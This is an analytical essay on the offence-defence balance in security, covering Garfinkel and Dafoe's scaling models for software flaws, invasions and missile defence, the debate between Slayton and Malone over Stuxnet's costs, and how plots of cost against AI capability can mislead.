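These are thought experiments, and no known invention has destroyed the civilisation that made it. Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

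### Spreading defence and restricting attack

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that governments should let defence-dominant technology spread widely and restrict offence-dominant technology that could cause a catastrophe. This rule doesn't call for restricting every tool that helps attackers more than defenders. For AI, they want governments to keep track of advanced chips, companies to protect their models from theft, and safeguards to stop users from getting help with weapons.

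Bostrom focuses on the order of inventions. His principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection comes first or at least soon after. For example, he would support better monitoring of disease outbreaks and discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build. Even if someone will eventually invent every dangerous technology, delaying one by a month could matter when each month without a defence carries a serious risk.

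But delay can't solve the problem if protection is impossible or much harder to develop than the weapon. For such cases, Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone, which would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He doesn't say whether governments should build such a system, since it could also help a tyrant stay in power. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can steer research away from the dangerous ones.

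The rule is harder to apply to AI than to uranium. Corsi and colleagues point out that the same AI system can favour attack in one use and defence in another. A model that helps a hospital's security staff find flaws can help a gang find the same flaws, so a government that restricts the whole model also weakens the hospital's defences. It would do better to restrict particular abilities or users, and to give defenders access first.

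A head start helps defenders a lot if costs are falling quickly. In the first calculation, keeping attackers one year behind reduces the ratio after two years from $20.80 to $2.08, slightly better than the $2.98 defenders would get by starting with a slow share of 2 percent. But the ratio still grows nearly tenfold in the following year unless defenders have used the time to automate their slow work.

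## The view that the answer depends on how much both sides spend

When inputs that attack and defence share become cheaper, both sides can do more with the same budget. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this often changes the outcome. In their models, equal growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's claim in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) is about growth in quantity. They borrow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between creating a new form of force, such as the first dreadnought battleships, and expanding an existing one, as Britain and Germany did when they later raced to build more dreadnoughts. The effects of a new weapon are hard to foresee because armies work out how to use it by trial and error. Garfinkel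 and Dafoe expect the effects of larger numbers to be more regular, and they think AI will often increase numbers, by giving both sides more drones or more software flaws to exploit.

### Two measures of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe write their contest success function as

E[S] = F(A, D).

A and D are the attacker's and defender's investments, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success. Success might mean the square kilometres captured or the number of missiles that hit. Investment can mean money or capabilities, such as soldiers. The models below use capabilities.

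The ratio for success fixes a goal, *s*, and compares the defence with the smallest attack that reaches the goal:

R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = *s*).

If a $2 million attack is just enough to beat a $6 million defence, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means an easier attack, so this is the inverse of Lynn-Jones's fraction.

Success from a ratio instead fixes the ratio between the two investments. If the defender invests *r* times as much as the attacker, the attacker's expected success is F(D/*r*, D). When *r* is 1, this is the attacker's expected success against a defender who invests the same amount.

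Both measures depend on D, so a fixed figure such as Lynn-Jones's 3:1 is enough only if F(2A, 2D) always equals F(A, D). For many defences, it doesn't. Half a wall along a border is nearly useless, because an invader can go around the end, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border in 1940, partly because of the cost, and the German plan took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

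### Searching the same software

A zero day is a software flaw that the software's developers and users don't know about. Attackers value zero days because nobody has fixed them. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four in Windows alone.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a program contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. The attacker therefore finds min(N, A) flaws and the defender finds min(N, D), where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. If the two sides search independently, the chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is (N − min(N, D)) / N. Multiplying the length of the attacker's list by this chance gives the number of zero days the attacker can expect:

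S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The table works this out for a program with 10 flaws.

| Effort on each side | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Zero days the attacker gains | Attack effort needed to gain one zero day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | No effort is enough |

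When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero days. Beyond effort 5, the attacker keeps finding more flaws, but the defender has repaired so many of them that fewer are usable. The ratio for success, which divides the defender's effort by the effort an attacker needs to expect one zero day, also rises and then falls. It is 2.5 when the defender's effort is 5, because the attacker needs only 2 units, and drops to 0.9 when the defender's effort is 9, because the attacker then needs 10.

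If both sides put in equal effort, the attacker's gain always peaks when each side finds half of the flaws. In a program with 1,000 flaws, that takes 500 units of effort from each side. If each side puts in only 10 units, the attacker gains 9.9 zero days, and if both double their effort, it gains 19.6. At this level, defensive searching achieves almost nothing. The security researcher Eric Rescorla reached a similar conclusion in 2005, arguing that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find. His conclusion holds in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model when effort is low but not when it is high.

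Later flaws are usually harder to find, so the defender needs more money for each one. Suppose the first of the 10 flaws costs $1,000 to find and each later one costs twice as much as the one before. Finding five then costs $31,000, and finding all ten costs just over $1 million. If both sides pay these prices, the attacker's advantage still peaks at five flaws, but the defender has to spend 33 times as much to find all ten, which a small company might never be able to afford.

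### Breaking through a border

Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model produces the same pattern with soldiers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly along the border. The attacker packs its army into as few places as it can. Each place has room for only so many soldiers, because crowded soldiers get in each other's way and are easy targets for artillery. Defenders have cover, so the attacker needs a larger force than the defender's wherever it wants to break through.

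Suppose the border has ten mountain passes, each pass has room for 1,000 soldiers, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. Garfinkel and Dafoe use these proportions in their illustration. If each side has 1,000 soldiers, there are 100 defenders at each pass. The attacker sends all 1,000 of its soldiers to one pass, loses 200, and gets 800 through.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each pass | Attackers who get through | Attackers needed to get 800 through | Attackers needed per defender |
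|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 0.67 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 800 | 4,000 | 1.00 |
| 4,500 | 450 | 400 | 8,000 | 1.78 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0 | No army is large enough | None |

At any single pass, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's numbers. But across the whole border, the force it needs to get 800 soldiers through varies from two-thirds the size of the defending army to more than any army could supply. The old military rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength describes the fighting at one point. Even if it is exactly right there, it doesn't give the ratio between the two armies as a whole.

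The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 show both parts of the model. A deception campaign made Germany guard many possible landing sites, so the Allies far outnumbered the defenders on the beaches they chose. The Allies were also close to the limit of how many troops those beaches could hold, and Sword Beach was badly congested. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have held every plausible beach in strength, while the Allies would have had little room to land more men.

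The model leaves out much, including reinforcements and differences between one stretch of border and another. A far more detailed model by the military analyst Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that increasing the size of forces favours the attacker up to a point and the defender beyond it.

### Four conditions for OD-scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalise from these cases to any contest over an attack surface. They give four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling, although it can also occur without them.

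- Local defence superiority: where the defender covers a point as fully as possible, an attack on that point achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point where it has much more coverage than the defender.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves something if it succeeds at even one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

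As both sides invest more, the attacker's success must rise and later fall, because with no investment the attacker achieves nothing. With some investment on both sides, it finds a gap and achieves something. Once the defender has saturated the attack surface, the attacker again achieves almost nothing.

This doesn't establish where the peak is or that anyone can afford to spend past it. Two rivals might spend their entire budgets for a century and still be on the part of the curve where growth in spending helps the attacker. The eventual advantage of defence would then make no difference to them.

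### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles, and use a model from the textbook authors Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. The attacker fires A missiles, and the defender divides D interceptors equally among them. Each interceptor has a chance P of destroying its missile, and a missile that survives has a chance Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

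S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose each interceptor works 90 percent of the time and every surviving missile hits. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, a tenth of the missiles hit: 1 of 10, 10 of 100, or 100 of 1,000. The ship takes more hits as both sides grow, so growth at a constant ratio always favours the attacker.

If one hit can sink the ship, the effect is severe. The ship has a 35 percent chance of stopping all 10 missiles, but less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of stopping all 100. To keep the expected number of hits at one, it needs 1 interceptor per missile against 10 missiles, 2 against 100 and 3 against 1,000. The required ratio therefore keeps rising, though slowly. (The cost of each missile and interceptor matters too, and the history of nuclear missile defence offers actual figures.)

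Defensive saturation would require something like a solid wall of interceptors around the ship, with no path open. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible even with unlimited interceptors, because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. A ship can also store and launch only a limited number.

Garfinkel and Dafoe are more hopeful about swarms of defensive drones. Unlike interceptors, drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the airspace. They conclude that OD-scaling, in which larger swarms help the attacker first and the defender later, is plausible here but far from certain. Their analysis assumes that drones are the main defence against a swarm, and they note that it matters less if defenders rely mostly on guns or weapons that cover a wide area. They wrote in 2019, before the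 mass use of cheap attack drones, and called such swarm attacks speculative.

### New flaws and shared tools

The software model matters most for AI, but it makes several assumptions that don't hold for real software. One is that nobody adds new flaws. Developers do add them, so defenders can never repair them all, which helps attackers. Saturation then means repairing flaws faster than they appear. In an example from Yun and colleagues, 100 new flaws arrive in each unit of time. If defenders can repair 100 in that time, attackers get to about 6.8 of them first. If defenders can repair 200, that falls to about 0.3. Defenders can still win by spending enough, but they have to spend more if developers use AI to write more code.

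Even if no new flaws are added, software may already contain too many for defenders to find and fix them all. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents search 20 open-source projects for bugs of all kinds, including many with no bearing on security. The best run found only 20.8 percent of the 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Repeated runs of the same model revealed a stable core of bugs that most runs found and a seemingly endless supply of others that runs found only rarely.

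A long tail of this kind favours the attacker. Suppose a program has 10 easy flaws, which both sides always find, and 1,000 obscure ones, of which each side finds 1 percent at random. The attacker gains no zero days from the easy flaws and an average of 9.9 from the obscure ones. If both sides become twice as good at finding obscure flaws, the attacker's average rises to 19.6. The program as a whole is therefore still at the start of the curve, even though the easy flaws have reached saturation.

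The assumption that the two sides search independently, by contrast, overstates how many zero days the attacker has. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender will have repaired more of the ones the attacker finds. In the program with 10 flaws, independent searches at effort 5 give the attacker 2.5 zero days on average. If the two sides' tools returned identical lists half of the time, the average would fall to 1.25.

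AI tools seem to find similar bugs. Paina and colleagues found that, within a given type of bug, a run of an OpenAI model typically overlapped 6.3 times as much with another run of the same model as with the maintainers' fixes. A defender who relies on people therefore gets little protection against an attacker who uses AI, and would get more by running the same AI first.

The tools also miss the same flaws. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight AI models 265 past code changes, each involving a known security flaw. The best four models each caught about three-quarters of the flaws. If their mistakes had been independent, there would have been only about one flaw that all four missed. In fact, all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. An attacker using the same models would miss these flaws too, but one who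 searches in a different way could find them.

But the overlap is far from complete. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could rediscover 95 catalogued flaws that AI had found. Four passes by the strongest model found 65 of them, and one pass by each of the four leading models would find about 68. On average, a single pass found only 68 percent of what the same model found in four. A defender who scans once can therefore miss flaws that an attacker finds by running the same tool four times.

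### Timing and repair

The software model has only one round. It compares the two lists at the end of a period, so the order in which each side found the flaws makes no difference. If an attacker finds a flaw in January and the defender finds it in June, the flaw does not count as a zero day in the model, although the attacker had five months to use it.

This makes the end of the curve look safer than it is. Suppose both sides find all 10 flaws over the course of a year, each in a random order. In the model, the attacker then has no flaws left to exploit. But the attacker would find about 5 of them first and have each to itself for an average of four months. If both sides searched ten times as fast, the attacker would still find about 5 first, but would have each to itself for only about 12 days. Growth in both sides' spending would therefore still help the defender, as long as 12 days was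 too short to do much damage. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that adding more rounds would not usually change the overall pattern, but they had not studied this in depth.

Repair is also instant in the model, which again makes defence look more effective than it is. If writing and installing a repair takes 30 days, the exposure in this example falls from about 150 days to 42 and can never go below 30. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a summary of models built at Georgetown University, found that if software could write both attacks and repairs instantly, 30 percent more computers would be exposed after 100 days than without the new technology. This is presumably because people would still take time to install the repairs. Getting users to install them five times as fast would cut the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities by about 25 percent.

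Attackers can also multiply while a flaw stays open. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a flaw that draws more attackers the more it already has. In the paper's example, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25, and attackers exploit the average flaw 34 times before it is repaired. When both sides' capabilities double, the number of attackers grows at 0.55 and defenders discover flaws at 0.50. The average number of exploits then has no upper limit, because a few flaws stay hidden long enough to attract very many attackers.

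That result depends on which rates double. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they leave, so the growth in their numbers more than triples. If every rate in the model doubled, including the rate at which new flaws appear, the average would stay at 34. It would also stay finite if attackers lost interest in a flaw over time, as they do in a second version of the model. The more robust finding is that the slower of the defender's two tasks, discovery and repair, sets the limit. A company that doubles its scanning budget gains little if its engineers have a year's worth of repairs waiting.

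### Spending is a choice

A contest success function gives the result of any two investments, but it doesn't predict how much each side will invest. An attacker will stop searching when too few of the flaws it finds are still usable. Suppose finding a flaw costs the attacker $50,000 and a zero day is worth $200,000. Searching is then profitable only if the defender has missed more than a quarter of the flaws, so the attacker gives up once the defender has found 75 percent, and the defender can stop there without finding the rest.

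If AI cuts the attacker's search cost to $5,000, the defender has to find 97.5 percent of the flaws to get the same effect, and at $500 it has to find 99.75 percent. The defender's search costs may have fallen just as much, but it now has to find the hardest flaws, which cost the most. An equal fall in costs can therefore hurt a defender who was relying on the attacker to give up, though it would help one who was already close to finding every flaw.

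*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who commits to a level of protection before the attacker decides whether to attack. As attacking becomes more expensive, the defender's best spending on discovery first rises and then falls, because a weaker defence is enough to deter the attacker. In one comparison, letting the defender pay for faster repair as well as discovery cut its total costs from 6.57 to 4.10 units.

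### Gaps that defenders cannot close

In the software model, a flaw stops being a danger once the defender has found it. But some gaps can't be repaired, and the defender can only watch them. Suppose a museum has ten possible ways in and four guards, each of whom can watch one. If the thieves and the guards each know of three ways in at random, the thieves will on average know of 2.1 that nobody is watching. If both sides know of all ten, six are unwatched, whereas none would be left open if the museum could brick up every entrance it found. Better searching by both sides helps the thieves here because the museum still has only four guards, however many entrances it knows about.

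A hospital can be in the museum's position if it depends on old medical equipment whose maker no longer issues fixes. AI that finds flaws in the equipment gives intruders more ways in, all of which the hospital has to watch. The hospital would do better to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the network than to look for more flaws.

In forgery, one side makes an item and the other decides whether to accept it, rather than both sides searching for gaps. If examining the item is enough to decide correctly, better AI on both sides eventually favours the defender. For example, an email attachment either contains harmful code or doesn't, so a perfect scanner would catch every harmful attachment, however skilled the attacker.

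Better AI can favour the forger when an item's authenticity depends on a fact outside the item. For example, the wording of an email can't show whether a company's finance director really wrote it. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of fakes. A forger who has only one attempt will probably fail, but one who can run the same detector in private needs about 100 attempts on average to produce a fake that passes. Even a perfect judge of style would only help that forger get the style right. Lohn and Jackson (2022), who built the models that CSET summarised, think people may overestimate AI's effect on fraudulent emails of this kind, but warn that more of them could go undetected. The company's best defence is to call the director on a number it already has instead of judging the email.

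## The view that there is no single balance to measure

Garfinkel and Dafoe replace a single ratio with a curve, but each curve describes only one kind of contest, such as a search for software flaws or an invasion across a border. Sceptics doubt that the results of such contests can be combined into one balance for a whole technology or period.

In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy reviewed the writing on offence and defence and found that authors were using incompatible definitions of the balance. Some defined it by how easily an army can take territory, and others by the character of the weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defence, or the reward for striking first. Nuclear missiles seem to favour attack under some of these definitions, because stopping a missile is much harder than launching one, and defence under others, because few governments would invade a country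 that could destroy their capital.

Changing the definition can also change what kind of claim a theory makes. The theory that offensive advantage tempts states to strike first is nearly a tautology if offensive advantage means that states gain by striking first. If it means that territory is easy to take, the theory is a claim about history that could be false. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague for either historical or theoretical work.

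### Skills, goals and value

Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology at Cornell University, argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that a balance in cyberspace exists only between particular adversaries. It depends on how well each side manages complicated technology and how complicated its goal is.

Slayton explains in the policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that well-run organisations can offset much of the advantage attackers seem to have because finding every flaw in a large system is difficult. These organisations check software for common errors before release and continually scan and update their networks. Two hospitals that run identical software may therefore face quite different odds of being breached.

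The difficulty of an attack also depends on the attacker's goal. An intruder who wants to copy files has to understand the computers, while one who wants to sabotage machinery has to understand the machinery as well. Engineers often pass on that knowledge without writing it down, so the attacker may need human spies. Slayton thinks attackers succeed so often mainly because their goals are simple and defenders manage their systems badly.

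Slayton would also count the value at stake by comparing each side's benefit minus its cost. If a target is worth $1 billion to each side, and attack costs $100 million and defence $10 million, the attacker's net benefit is $900 million and the defender's is $990 million. The costs differ tenfold, but both sides have ample reason to pay. This comparison is a better predictor of whether anyone will attack than a cost ratio. But it doesn't measure the technology alone, because the result changes whenever either side revalues the target.

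### Two estimates of what Stuxnet cost

Slayton's test case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used to attack Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges. Slayton estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, and that the operation set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months.

Patrick Malone, a US Army major, had reached the opposite result in a master's thesis, *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace* (2012). Malone estimates the cost of the attack at $4.7 million and the cost of the defence at $34.3 million, or $7.30 of defence for each dollar of attack.

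For the attack, Malone counts ten people working for four years at US government salaries ($3.5 million), their computing infrastructure ($242,000) and one centrifuge ($20,000), and adds 25 percent for secrecy. Iran's security spending was not public, so Malone assumes that Iran spent 7.8 percent of its nuclear budget on security, the same share as the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons. Malone puts Iran's yearly nuclear budget at about $440 million, the average of three guesses that run from $224 million to $826 million.

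Slayton and Malone roughly agree on the cost of the defence, so their disagreement is almost all about the cost of the attack. Slayton considers intelligence the main expense, because the attackers had to learn details such as how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. Malone describes extensive reconnaissance and tests on working centrifuges, but counts nothing for spying and the price of only one centrifuge.

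The 25 percent for secrecy is also probably too low. Malone takes it from a memoir about secret aircraft projects at Lockheed, where it covered security requirements and overhead. Stuxnet's makers also had to hide the attack itself. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes an estimate by Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, because the damage had to look like the result of unreliable equipment. Attackers willing to break the centrifuges openly might have paid less than half as much.

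Other estimates of the attack's cost vary just as widely. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) reports a figure of $1 billion from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. Costin Raiu, a former research director at the security company Kaspersky, doubted that figure and put the cost at $20 million, according to a reader's comment under Cluley's security blog article *Stuxnet*.

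Malone's figure for the defence is no more certain. It covers one year of Iranian spending, although the attackers worked for four years. It also includes physical security, which Malone thought mattered in this case, whereas the US agency spent only about 0.26 percent of its budget on information security. The table shows how the ratio changes under different choices.

| Cost of the attack | Cost of the defence | Defence per dollar of attack |
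|---|---|---|
| Malone's $4.7 million | All nuclear security for one year, $34.3 million | $7.30 |
| Malone's $4.7 million | All nuclear security for four years, $137 million | $29 |
| Malone's $4.7 million | Information security for one year, $1.1 million | $0.24 |
| Malone's $4.7 million | Information security for four years, $4.5 million | $0.96 |
| Raiu's $20 million | All nuclear security for one year, $34.3 million | $1.72 |
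| Slayton's "hundreds of millions", taken as $300 million | Slayton's "tens of millions", taken as $30 million | $0.10 |
| De Volkskrant's $1 billion | All nuclear security for one year, $34.3 million | $0.03 |

Slayton is probably right that the attack cost more than the defence. The operation Malone describes would be very hard to carry out for $4.7 million, and the attackers would have matched Iran's yearly defence bill by spending $34 million. But if the defence bill should cover four years, they would have had to spend $137 million to match it, which makes the case closer. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton describes the Stuxnet figures as order-of-magnitude estimates made in retrospect, so the tenfold gap is only a rough estimate.

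Both authors compare what the two sides spent. A cost-exchange ratio should instead use what Iran would have had to spend to stop the attack. If Iran had doubled its security budget and kept Stuxnet out, Malone's ratio would have risen from $7.30 to $14.60, making a successful defence look like a bigger advantage for the attacker.

The same flaw affects Malone's other case, the 2007 attacks that flooded Estonian websites with traffic. Malone estimates that the attackers paid $72,000 to rent hijacked computers for a month and that the defenders spent $30.5 million, or $424 for each dollar of attack. Most of the defenders' figure is a guess at everything the Estonian government spent on computer security that year. For one low-budget attacker against one low-budget company, Malone gets $1.32, and for all attackers and companies in the United States, about $132. A range this wide supports the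 sceptics better than it supports Malone's conclusion that cyberspace favours attack.

Slayton thinks cost mattered little to either side, because both valued Iran's nuclear programme at about $10 billion a year. At that rate, a three-month delay would be worth $2.5 billion, more than the highest estimate of Stuxnet's cost. The attackers could have spent far more than Iran and still considered the operation worthwhile.

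Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier and doubts the whole framework of offence and defence. Slayton replies that many states want to cause physical damage through computers and points to the blackouts that Russian attacks caused in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016.

Valeriano and Slayton also disagree about whether better data would help. Valeriano expects public breaches and military exercises to yield success rates. Slayton doubts it, because intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost of an attack. An organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise told Slayton that they didn't record how many attempts a successful breach took, partly because doing so would distract the participants.

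### Fixing the contest

Glaser and Kaufmann had already answered critics such as Levy in their 1998 article. They argued that an analyst can measure the balance by specifying the two states and the attacker's goal, and assuming that each side uses its best available strategy. The task then resembles the assessments that military staffs routinely make of possible wars. The assumption about strategy prevents blunders from affecting the measurement. Germany's victory over France in 1940, for example, is weak evidence of an offensive advantage if a better French deployment would have stopped it.

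This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it largely gives up general claims about a technology. Anyone who says that drones or AI favour the attacker has to name the attacker, the defender and the goal, and has to repeat the assessment for each new pair of opponents, because the result may be reversed.

Assuming the best strategies also leaves out what Slayton considers most important. If attackers succeed mainly because defenders manage their networks badly, an analyst who followed Glaser and Kaufmann might find that defence has the advantage even while real companies keep losing to attackers. A company could use that finding to see what good management would achieve, but an insurer should not use it to forecast next year's claims.

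### From the balance to the outcome

Even an exact ratio would not settle whether states end up better or worse off. In Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, wars are most destructive at an intermediate balance, and states' welfare is lowest there. Welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage, and partly recovers when offence has one.

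Each of two identical states has one unit of resources per period and spends *a* of it on arms. They split an issue worth *v*. If peace lasts, each state's payoff is

(1 − *a* + *v*/2) / (1 − *δ*),

where *δ* is how much a state values the next period relative to the current one. If they fight, each state's expected payoff is

1 − *a* + *p* × (*v* − *c* + *δ*(1 + *μ*)) / (1 − *δ*).

Here *p* is the chance of winning, which depends on the balance, *c* is the cost of the war to the winner in each period, and *μ* is the value of the loser's territory. The winner no longer needs an army, and the loser gets nothing more.

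The table shows how this can produce a U-shape, using invented values of 0.9 for *δ*, 0.2 for *v*, and 0.5 for both *μ* and *p*.

| Situation | Spending on arms (*a*) | Cost of war (*c*) | Payoff per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence, cheap peace | 0.1 | None | 10.00 |
| Weaker defence, costly peace | 0.5 | None | 6.00 |
| Neither side favoured, long war | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.25 |
| Strong offence, short war | 0.2 | 0.3 | 7.05 |

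As attacking gets easier, states need more arms to deter each other, so peace becomes more expensive. Extra arms have the most effect on who wins when neither attack nor defence has the advantage. States that expect war therefore arm most heavily in that case, and the fighting is more likely to stall. When offence is very strong, being the attacker matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states arm less and wars end sooner.

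Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where warlords fought for over a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and better military organisation then let three successive leaders unite the country, and more than 250 years of peace followed. China's Warring States period ended similarly, when improved siege technology helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years.

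This is a weak argument for welcoming offensive weapons, and Bressler and colleagues themselves urge caution. Leaders often expect a quick victory and get a long war, as happened when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980. The payoff of 7.05 is also an average of the winner's 13.3 and the loser's 0.8, and the loser ceases to exist. The model assumes that the winner survives to enjoy its gains, so it doesn't cover weapons that would ruin both sides.

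Still, if the model is even roughly right, the same shift towards offence could leave states better or worse off, depending on where the balance stood before.

### Comparisons that remain possible

The sceptics are right that no single number can describe a technology, because the result depends on how an analyst weights each kind of attack. Suppose that stealing a company's password list costs $5,000 and preventing the theft costs $20,000, so the ratio of defence cost to attack cost is 4. Sabotaging a power station costs $5 million and preventing it costs $1 million, a ratio of 0.2. If there are 99 thefts for every act of sabotage, the average ratio per attack is about 4, and offence appears to have the advantage. But preventing all 100 attacks costs $2.98 million, while carrying them out costs $5.5 million. The ratio of those totals is 0.54, which makes defence appear to have the advantage.

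This objection does not rule out either of the two original ratios, because each describes a specific attack on a specific target. Like any cost-exchange ratio, they also need a specified level of protection and costs counted the same way for both sides.

Analysts can also ask how a ratio changes without knowing which side is ahead overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* takes this approach. It finds no consensus among scholars on whether cyberspace favours attack today, and considers only which way AI will push the balance. Evidence could answer that question for any one kind of attack. If AI cut the cost of stealing the password list to $500 and the cost of preventing the theft to $10,000, the ratio for that theft would rise from 4 to 20, whatever happened at the power station.

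## How plots of cost against capability mislead

People usually chart the cost of one attack on one target, and the cost of defending against it, as two lines plotted against time or a measure of capability such as the test scores of AI models. The target does not always become unsafe when the lines cross, though readers tend to assume it does. Something important can also change without the lines ever crossing, which readers may miss.

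### Lines that never cross

Suppose an attack costs $1 million this year and defence against it costs $10 million. The cost of the attack falls tenfold every year. The table shows what happens if the cost of defence also falls tenfold every year, and if it falls only fivefold.

| Year | Attack | Defence, falling tenfold | Defence per dollar of attack | Defence, falling fivefold | Defence per dollar of attack |
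|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $10 million | $10 | $10 million | $10 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 | $2 million | $20 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10 | $400,000 | $40 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10 | $80,000 | $80 |

If attack costs $1 million and defence costs $10 million, and both costs fall tenfold each year, defence always costs ten times as much as attack. On a logarithmic axis, the two lines are parallel. On a linear axis, the gap shrinks from $9 million to $9,000 in three years, so the lines seem to merge and defence appears to have caught up.

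When the cost of defence falls only fivefold a year, the ratio of defence cost to attack cost doubles every year. The linear chart looks almost the same as before because the gap still shrinks, from $9 million to $79,000. On the logarithmic chart, the lines spread apart.

These lines never cross after the chart begins. If the same rates held earlier, the lines crossed about 3.3 years before that, when attack and defence each cost $2.1 billion. Hardly anyone could have paid for the attack then, so the time of the crossing, supposedly the moment of danger, was probably safer than any year in the table.

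What each side can afford is a better guide. A defender with $5 million can't pay for protection at the start. In the fivefold case, the defender can afford it after about five months, and it costs $2 million after a year, even though the ratio has got worse. Over the same year, the cost of the attack falls from $1 million to $100,000, which far more people can afford. Whether the defender ends up safer depends partly on whether the $2 million stops one attempt or all of them.

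The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a similar mistake in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967). He recalls people asking whether he would buy a $100 nylon vest to protect himself from a five-cent bullet. Anyone who values their life will buy the vest, even though the 2,000-to-1 ratio makes it look like a bad investment. The ratio matters to the attacker, whose five cents are well spent if they force an enemy to spend $100.

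Schelling also argues that a dollar of one side's money may matter less than a dollar of the other's, so an analyst needs an exchange rate to compare them. Treating the crossing as decisive assumes a rate of one to one. That may be reasonable for two equally rich rivals who will both spend everything they have on the contest, since the crossing then shows which would run out of money first, but it is not reasonable for a gang attacking a bank.

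### The surface behind the lines

"Defence costs $10 million" is an incomplete statement, because the price depends on how strong an attack the defence must stop and how reliably. An invented formula for the attacker's chance of success shows why:

p = A / (A + 1 + 0.8 × D).

A and D are the attacker's and defender's spending, in millions of dollars at first-year prices. An attacker who spends $1 million has an even chance against an undefended target, and a defender who spends $10 million cuts that chance to 10 percent. The two lines start at these points. The table gives the attacker's chance for other budgets.

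| Attacker spends | No defence | $10 million of defence | $20 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| $2 million | 67% | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| $10 million | 91% | 53% | 37% | 11% |

If the table covered every pair of attacker and defender budgets, it would form a surface whose height is the attacker's chance of success. Each line on the usual chart is based on one slice of that surface. The attack line assumes an undefended target and a 50% chance of success. That chance costs the attacker $1 million, but it would cost $9 million if the defender had already spent $10 million.

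The defence line assumes a $1 million attack with a 10 percent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 1 percent would cost the defender about $122 million, while cutting it only to 40 percent would cost $625,000, less than the attack. An analyst can therefore put the defence line above or below the attack line just by choosing the level of protection.

The surface also shows how the attacker's chance of success changes when budgets stay the same, for example at $1 million a year for the attacker and $10 million for the defender. If attack gets ten times cheaper every year and defence five times, the attacker's chance rises from about 11 percent to 20 percent after one year, 33 percent after two and 50 percent after three. If both get ten times cheaper every year, it stays at about 11 percent.

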